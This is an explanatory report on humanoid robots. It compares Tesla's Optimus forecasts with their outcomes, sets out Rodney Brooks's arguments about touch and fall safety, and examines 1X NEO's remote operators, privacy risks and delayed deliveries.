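Tesla claimed on X in June 2024 that two Optimus robots were "performing tasks in the factory autonomously". On Tesla's January 2026 earnings call, Musk said that Optimus had done some basic tasks but was "not in usage in our factories in a material way". Electrek's headline described this as an admission that no Optimus robots were doing useful work. Musk's statement is consistent with a few robots being in training, but not with the thousands he had forecast a year earlier. He did not answer when asked on the call how many robots Tesla had.

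A week before that call, Musk said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that Tesla would sell humanoids by the end of 2027, as Axios' *Elon Musk* (2026) reports. By October, Tesla planned to start with industrial customers, according to Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026).

| Date | Musk's forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 | Source of forecast |
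|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype "sometime next year" | Met: a prototype walked on stage in September 2022 | The Drive |
| April 2022 | Production starts within two years | Missed by more than two years | Quartz |
| September 2022 | The public can buy one in three to five years | Open until September 2027; Tesla takes no orders yet | The Vibes |
| June 2024 | At least 1,000 robots work in Tesla's factories by 2025 | Missed | Electrek |
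| January 2025 | Tesla builds roughly 10,000 in 2025, and several thousand do useful things by the end of the year | Missed; Electrek found no evidence of even hundreds | Electrek |
| January 2026 | Sales begin by the end of 2027 | Open | Axios |
| January 2026 | Significant production volume comes "probably" at the end of 2026 | Early production has begun; Tesla gives no count | Electrek |
| October 2026 | Outside deliveries start around the end of 2027, with industrial jobs first | Open; Musk repeated the date in December | Lambert |

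*Elon Musk debuts humanoid Tesla robot to cheering crowd* (Krisher and O'Brien, 2022) reports that the prototype that met the first forecast walked slowly and awkwardly, and that three men carried a newer version onto the stage. The forecast Musk made in January 2025 was the worst miss, because he was predicting what his own company would do in its own factories within eleven months.

The missed forecasts also matter for safety, because several thousand robots at work in 2025 would have produced a record that outsiders could ask to see. Tesla has no record comparable to the 65,000 hours that Agility's robots worked behind barriers, or even the 1,250 hours of Figure's pilot at BMW. Still, delaying a robot is better than releasing an unsafe one, and Tesla has not sent Optimus to customers just to meet a date.

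At the shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk again gave the fourth quarter of 2027 as the date, this time for a "very useful" robot that Tesla can build at scale. Accounts differ on when it would reach homes. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports him saying that this could happen in roughly a year, while 凤凰网's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026) puts industrial customers first and homes later, as production grows. Hale's *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* (2026) compares four reports of the meeting and finds the same disagreement. Tesla's quarterly report has a dash instead of a figure for Optimus production capacity.

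Tesla has not announced a price either. In 2022 Musk suggested one below $20,000, according to Dawn's *No Terminator*. 凤凰网 reports that the cost of making an Optimus is approaching the level Tesla expects for the Cybercab, a car it offers at $29,990.

### Hands, wear and a school for robots

Musk was more candid about the engineering on the third-quarter call in October 2026. He said Tesla had begun early production in Fremont, California, where it used to build the Model S and Model X, and had installed most of a line designed to make a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. Reaching that rate would take at least another year because parts of the design were still changing. In July, Musk had warned that this would be the hardest product Tesla had ever scaled because every part is new and no supply chain exists, according to the transcript on AllMind.

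The hand is the main hardware problem. Its fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but durable enough for constant use, and they can't heal like skin. One of Tesla's engineers also said the reliability of the custom gears was still a concern. Musk said Tesla had to make sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use.

Wear is a safety problem as well as a cost. A robot with a worn finger can drop a heavy part on someone's foot, and a broken knee gear can make it fall even when its software is working perfectly, which a stop button can't prevent. Tesla would need to replace each joint before it fails, but it's hard to know how long joints will last while the design is still changing. Tesla also plans to put a new computer chip, AI5, into Optimus around April 2027, which leaves about eight months to gain experience with it before the first outside deliveries.

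Optimus's AI is also unfinished. Tesla collects driving data from its customers' cars, but it has no comparable fleet of Optimus robots. It therefore wants to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. They will first learn from recordings of people, then practise in simulation and in the real world. Tesla would learn a lot from this practice about falls and broken gears, but little about injuries if no people were in the room.

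In October Musk also promised a video, within a month or two, of Optimus doing tasks nobody had programmed in advance. He complained that many humanoid demonstrations are scripted routines that would fail in real conditions. According to 科创板日报's *特斯拉人形机器人或迎新进展* (2026), in November he again promised the video within two months, which moved the latest date from December to January.

In early December, Tesla's British branch posted a film of a robotic hand to advertise a showing at Battersea Power Station in London. The hand assembles a watch, picks up a raspberry without crushing it and adds the last card to a house of cards. 박 (2026), in *테슬라 로봇 손, 시계 조립하고 산딸기도 살며시*, considers it a concept film, so it is not evidence of what the hand can do. According to 财联社's *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026), Musk told shareholders that demonstrations are relatively easy and that the hard part is working reliably for long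 periods without engineers watching.

### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum and has built robots for decades, thinks Tesla and Figure are training their robots on the wrong data. His essay appeared on 26 September 2025 (Edwards, 2025, *Pioneering roboticist Rodney Brooks says humanoid robots matching human skills*). By then Tesla was moving away from motion-capture suits and teleoperation. Its workers wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras and filmed themselves folding shirts or picking things up.

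Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* begins with three successes of machine learning: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In each case, engineers first put the data into a form that suited learning. Speech systems, for example, cut sound into short overlapping frames and split them into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to carry voices over long distances. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. Brooks thinks more video will not help, because it leaves out what the fingers feel.

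He cites as evidence a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are anaesthetised, she takes about four times as long and fumbles repeatedly, although she can see the match as well as before. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

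The film shows what happens when someone who learned with touch loses it. One reader of the essay objected that a machine could learn the same task from other signals. Another cited a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work requires, such as finding the right object in a bag without looking.

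Another reader's comparison with language models is harder to dismiss. Many researchers expected that a machine could not master language without experience of the world, and Brooks admits that the success of text alone surprised him. But a language model learns from text and produces text, while a robot that learns from video has to produce forces, which the video doesn't contain. It must learn those from another source, such as its own practice.

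Tesla's Academy would provide such practice, which suggests that the company no longer relies on video alone. Its trouble with fingers also fits Brooks's remark that nobody has built jointed fingers robust enough for real industrial work. Neither fact proves that touch is what's missing, since Musk blames wear and the AI's architecture.

In Figure's test in 30 homes, learning from human recordings raised the success rate from 8% to 56%. This is the best evidence against Brooks, but it is weaker than it seems because handling beds and towels takes little precision. Brooks already accepts in his essay that robots can fold towels with a simple pinch accurate to a few centimetres. Figure 03 also has touch sensors in its fingertips.

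Other makers are also adding touch. The Singaporean company Sharpa makes a hand with more than 1,000 touch-sensing points in each fingertip, about as many as there are receptors in a human fingertip, and in January 2026 its robot dealt cards to visitors at a trade fair in Las Vegas. 1X has given NEO touch-sensing hands. This supports Brooks's view of what robots need. But if the missing sensors are already on sale, his forecast that even minimally dexterous humanoids are more than ten years from profitable use looks too pessimistic. Brooks also has a commercial interest in the question, since his company builds wheeled warehouse robots.

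### Three metres from a walking robot

In the essay's section on walking, Brooks explains that today's humanoids are stiff and balance by using powerful motors to pump energy into the legs whenever they start to tip. The legs push that energy back into the ground within a fraction of a second if the robot recovers, but if it falls, they swing freely and fast and can badly injure anyone they hit.

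Small humanoids give a false sense of security about larger ones. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions and materials, has eight times the mass, so Brooks estimates that it has eight times the energy. That is correct for a leg swinging at the same speed, but it underestimates the energy of a fall, which is sixteen times as great because the larger robot also falls from twice the height.

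Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size robot that is walking. That distance is reasonable for a machine as tall as Optimus, which could stagger a step before it fell. Brooks was too close to a Digit when it fell some years ago, and he has not gone near a walking one since. He does not expect full-size walking robots to be certified for use around people until someone builds a much safer kind. Agility, which is betting on Digit 5, disagrees.

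Guests at "We, Robot" were well within three metres of the robots, and walking was the part that software controlled. *Tesla Optimus makes its UK public debut at Battersea Power Station* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that Tesla invited visitors to take selfies with Optimus at Battersea on 5 and 6 December 2026. The risk is lower if the robot stands still, but not zero. Tesla's first industrial customers could use a fence to keep people three metres away, but few home kitchens are large enough for that.

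## 1X NEO: a home robot that a person may be steering

1X advertises its use of remote operators, unlike Tesla, which did not announce the ones at its 2024 event. The company, which began in Norway and now builds its robots in California, started taking orders in October 2025 for NEO, a humanoid for household chores. It offered buyers the help of a 1X employee who would guide the robot through anything it couldn't yet do. The launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), calls NEO "the safest, most affordable, and most capable humanoid on earth". The safety claim rests mainly on the robot's body. If NEO is light, soft and yielding, a mistake by the software or the operator should do less harm.

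### A light body that yields

NEO is 168 cm tall and weighs 30 kg, according to the product page, 1X's *NEO Home Robot*. If its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, a fall releases up to

E = 30 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 265 joules,

about half as much as a fall by Figure 03 and less than a quarter as much as one by Digit 5. The low weight is NEO's best safety feature, because it works whatever the software does. The advantage shrinks when the robot carries something. NEO can carry 25 kg, and with that load at waist height a fall releases about 485 joules, close to the figure for an empty-handed Figure 03. Stairs are worse, since a tumble down a flight 2.7 m high adds almost 800 joules, though spread over several impacts.

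A soft polymer lattice covers NEO from head to toe. Like Figure 03's padding, it lowers the peak force of an impact, but the fall still releases 265 joules. Stopping the whole fall within 5 cm takes an average force of 5,300 newtons, and stopping it within 10 cm takes 2,650, which is still nine times the robot's weight.

NEO's joints also yield when pushed. Motors move them by pulling on braided cords, which 1X calls tendons, with much less gearing than usual. Many robot hands use gear ratios of 100:1 or 200:1, while 1X's *NEO's Hands* (2026) gives ratios of about 5:1 to 15:1. The motor inertia that a person feels when pushing on a joint grows with the square of this ratio, so the same motor has a hundredth of the inertia at 10:1 that it has at 100:1. Low gearing needs a stronger and heavier motor, however, which cancels part of this reduction. A joint that yields to a push probably also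 yields to the robot's own weight, so NEO's legs are likely to fold if it loses power.

The only injury measure on the product page is "HIC <250". HIC is the Head Injury Criterion, a measure that carmakers use in crash tests. It is the highest value, over any short interval from t₁ to t₂, of

HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × (average acceleration of the head)^2.5,

with time in seconds and acceleration in multiples of gravity. A steady 49 g for 15 milliseconds gives about 250. US crash-test rules allow 700 for an adult dummy and 390 for a one-year-old, so 250 is a good result if it holds for the worst blow NEO can deliver. 1X gives the number without the test conditions, so a buyer can't tell whether it describes a fall or a swinging arm, or an adult's head or a child's. HIC also counts only acceleration. A toddler's head trapped between the robot and the floor hardly accelerates at all, however hard the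 robot presses.

The same specification lists a top running speed of 6.2 metres per second and a top hand speed of 8 metres per second. At its top running speed, NEO has about 577 joules of kinetic energy, more than twice what it releases in a fall. The 2 kg hand and forearm from the Figure 03 example, which had 9 joules there, would have 64 joules at NEO's top hand speed. These are hardware limits, and 1X can set lower ones in software for home use, but the robot's safety then depends again on software as well as hardware.

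### Kettles, cats and the new hands

In July 2026, 1X showed the hands it plans to ship on every NEO. Sensors in the skin measure how hard an object presses, where it touches and whether it is starting to slip, so the robot can tighten its grip before dropping a glass. A fingertip can press with up to 45 newtons, about the weight of a 4.6 kg bag. 1X calls this kind of hand "gentle by construction", and its films show the fingers giving way when someone hits them with a hammer or shuts them in a drawer. The films are good evidence that the hand survives rough treatment, but weaker evidence about what happens when the hand itself is moving. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, finds the hardware impressive but thinks it still needs reliable autonomy before it can do everyday chores.

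A soft body doesn't protect people from boiling water that a robot spills. Bernt Børnich, 1X's founder and chief executive, seemed to accept this in 2025. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports him saying that NEO can't pick up anything hot, sharp or too heavy. Yet 1X lists pouring tea from a kettle and using a screwdriver among the new hands' skills. It doesn't say whether the tea was hot or whether the rule has changed.

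Children and pets are a problem for any two-legged robot. A cat can get under its feet, and a toddler who hangs on a yielding arm may pull the robot over. The draft ISO standard for balancing robots does not cover homes, so the closest fit is ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots.

### How an operator enters the home

According to 1X, NEO works autonomously by default. If the robot doesn't know how to do a chore, the owner can use a phone app to list the chores and schedule a session in what the company calls Expert Mode. A 1X employee then puts on a Quest 3 virtual reality headset, looks through the robot's cameras and moves its arms with two hand controllers. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) reports that employees take over only with the owner's permission. 1X also promises to blur faces and to let owners mark parts of the home as off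 limits, according to DroneXL (2025).

These limits are sensible, but the owner is the one who consents. A guest, a cleaner or a teenage son may not know that a stranger is looking at the room. Blurring still leaves a lot visible, such as the post on the kitchen table, and NEO also has four microphones.

1X's terms for the recordings are less demanding than Børnich's description of them. He said that anyone who buys NEO in 2026 accepts a "social contract" under which the company gets data, because without it "we can't make the product better". In its FAQ, which TechRadar quotes, 1X promises not to sell the data or build a profile of the owner, and says owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO. His description and the FAQ can both be true if opting out keeps recordings out of training, though an operator would still have to see the kitchen to clean it.

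### What Joanna Stern saw

Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO at 1X's headquarters before the launch, according to The Shortcut's *Neo 1X is a humanoid robot that’ll try to do the housework*. DroneXL reports that NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a fridge, five minutes to put a few glasses and dishes into a dishwasher and two minutes to fold a sweater. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025) quotes Stern as writing that the robot nearly toppled over while closing the dishwasher.

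NEO did none of these tasks autonomously, as Fortune (2025) also notes. An operator in a headset controlled the robot for all of them. 1X's product page says an operator can "remotely supervise" NEO, which understates that control.

The test gave no evidence that NEO could work autonomously, no more than three months before the start of the year in which 1X had promised to ship it. DroneXL went further and concluded that NEO couldn't do a single task by itself, which the test doesn't quite show, because 1X could have had software that it didn't yet trust in front of a reporter. John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, called the product "nothing but a scam" and doubted that 1X would ever achieve practical autonomy. Technology reviewer Marques Brownlee complained more gently that companies now announce products before finishing them.

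1X let a reporter watch the operator at work, so "scam" is the wrong word for the company. It is fairer to criticize Børnich's forecast that NEO would do "most of the things in your home autonomously" when it shipped in 2026, though with varying quality.

### Does 1X need its customers' homes?

Børnich defends the use of operators by saying they produce the data that will make them unnecessary. The AI model can learn from recordings of operators at work, as Figure's first Helix did. Homes vary far more than factories do, so a robot trained in a laboratory kitchen will often fail in a real one. Børnich said on NVIDIA's podcast that robots can learn to be careful around a pet, or to hold a door for an elderly person, only if they "live and learn among us".

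The first half of this argument is convincing, since Figure's results show how much a robot can gain from a large collection of human activity. But they also weaken the second half, because Figure's collection comes from people who record themselves, which doesn't require a robot in a customer's living room. Such recordings don't include the robot's own mistakes or how people and animals react to it. That makes Børnich's example of the pet a good one, but 1X could collect much of this data in its employees' homes.

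NEO also works out its movements using 1X's World Model, which is built around a network that generates video. 1X claims that this lets NEO cope with clutter and changing light. In April 2026, 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) reported that NEOs were using the model to learn practical tasks at the company's plant, such as stocking parts for the assembly workers. In November, 1X's chief designer shared a film in which a NEO head without a body picks a movie and starts it on a television. A smart speaker can do something similar without any risk of hurting someone.

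1X does not appear to have published how much of its work NEO does without an operator. Such a figure would need to specify whether it measures tasks or working time. For example, a robot might open doors and switch off lights 57 times by itself, at 20 seconds each, and need an operator for three 20-minute chores. It would be autonomous in 95% of its tasks but only 24% of its working time.

The price gives 1X a reason to raise that share quickly. If an operator costs $20 an hour, one hour of help a day costs about $600 a month, more than the $499 subscription. This pressure is healthy if the software is ready, but it could also lead 1X to withdraw operators too early or have one person watch several robots at once.

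### The 2026 delivery promise

Børnich once expected to deliver NEO to homes between 2027 and 2030, according to Heise's *1X shows humanoid robot Neo for domestic use*. Using human operators probably allowed 1X to bring the date forward, since the robot no longer had to learn to do a chore before it shipped.

In October 2025, 1X offered NEO for $20,000 with priority delivery in 2026, or for $499 a month with later delivery. It planned to start deliveries mainly in the United States and expand to other countries from 2027. 1X wrote that buyers booked 10,000 robots, its entire production for the next year, within five days. Each booking required only a refundable $200 deposit, so 10,000 bookings would bring in $2 million, compared with $200 million if all the robots were sold at full price.

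By April 2026, 1X was more cautious about deliveries. Børnich wrote that some customers would get their NEO that year and "some will get them later", and that the robots then being built were going first to 1X's own staff for development and testing in homes. In July the company reported that it had made hundreds of the new hands and had the capacity to make 10,000 that year. Each robot needs two, so the hands already made were enough for fewer than 500 robots, and 10,000 would be enough for 5,000, half the number that customers had booked.

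Reports from autumn 2026 disagree about whether NEO has reached customers. On 25 October, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра described NEO as already on sale but run by an operator in a headset, in an article titled *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры* ("Humanoids have finally come to apartments", 2026). Nine days later, Koetsier's *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (2026) still called NEO "upcoming" and said Børnich had promised it for homes that year. Both accounts could be right if "on sale" refers to the preorders and the apartments belong to 1X employees. Koetsier's wording suggests that customers were still waiting in early November. It is unclear whether any paying customer had received a NEO by early December, so the 2026 promise remains open.

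### Objections to a stranger at the controls

TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about a robot that learns from data in their homes. Of the 870 who answered, 39% called it awful and a total breach of privacy, while 47% were unsure but thought a housekeeping robot would be awesome. Only 6% were happy to let it train in their homes. These self-selected respondents don't represent the public, but they are probably keener on gadgets than most people.

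Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer who used to head the internet bureau at the New York Attorney General's office, told TechRadar that data from a home robot like NEO can include live video of a household's children. She warned that once a company has trained a model on someone's data, it is "virtually impossible to completely unwind". An owner who opts out after a year may therefore prevent further use of their data but not undo the earlier use. McGee also said that a subpoena, a search warrant or an intruder could expose recordings that the owner believes are private. 1X's promise not to sell data doesn't reduce these risks, though storing less data would.

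An intruder who took control of NEO could open drawers and doors as well as see through its camera. A stolen password might be enough, because the owner can steer the robot from anywhere in the world with a phone and a headset. TechRadar considers a remote-controlled ransacking of someone's home very unlikely. That is reasonable while few homes have a NEO, but the robots would become a more attractive target if 1X reached the rate of 100,000 a year that it hopes for by the end of 2027. A hostile operator would also have no reason to move the robot gently, so the best protection would be limits on speed and force that nobody can change remotely.

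Even a well-intentioned operator sees the room with a delay. If the connection adds 0.2 seconds and the operator takes a quarter of a second to react, a NEO walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 63 cm before it responds. The robot therefore needs to stop for a child by itself. 1X puts an NVIDIA computer in every NEO to run safety-critical functions on board, so the robot has the hardware to do this. The same computer should be able to keep the robot upright if the connection drops. In its posts on the factory and the hands, 1X doesn't explain what NEO does next. The right response depends on what the robot is doing, since standing still is fine beside a sofa but not halfway up the stairs or while holding a full kettle.

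Homes are also messy in ways that are hard to plan for. Road to VR imagines an operator who spills laundry detergent and can't clean it up, and a robot that slips where the dog has urinated on a marble floor. 1X says the World Model handles chaos and a person can help when it doesn't. Figure's robot cleared only 40% of living rooms in houses it hadn't seen before, so NEO is likely to need its operators' help often.

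An operator adds judgement that software still lacks. A person recognizes that a puddle is slippery, and knows that a child who has gone quiet behind the sofa may be about to jump out. But the operator has almost no sense of touch. Road to VR compares the work to pouring wine with numb hands, which recalls the match-lighting film that Brooks cites. NEO's new hands can detect when an object slips, but ordinary hand controllers can't relay this to the operator. The safest arrangement is probably for the operator to decide what to do while the robot's software limits force, maintains balance and stops for people.

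The operator's judgement is available only during a scheduled session. NEO acts alone for the rest of the day, and a clean safety record from operated sessions would be little evidence of how safely it does so. Owners can reduce the risk by scheduling chores for when they are out. This keeps people away from the robot, much as a workcell does, but pets may still be home and nobody is there to watch the operator.
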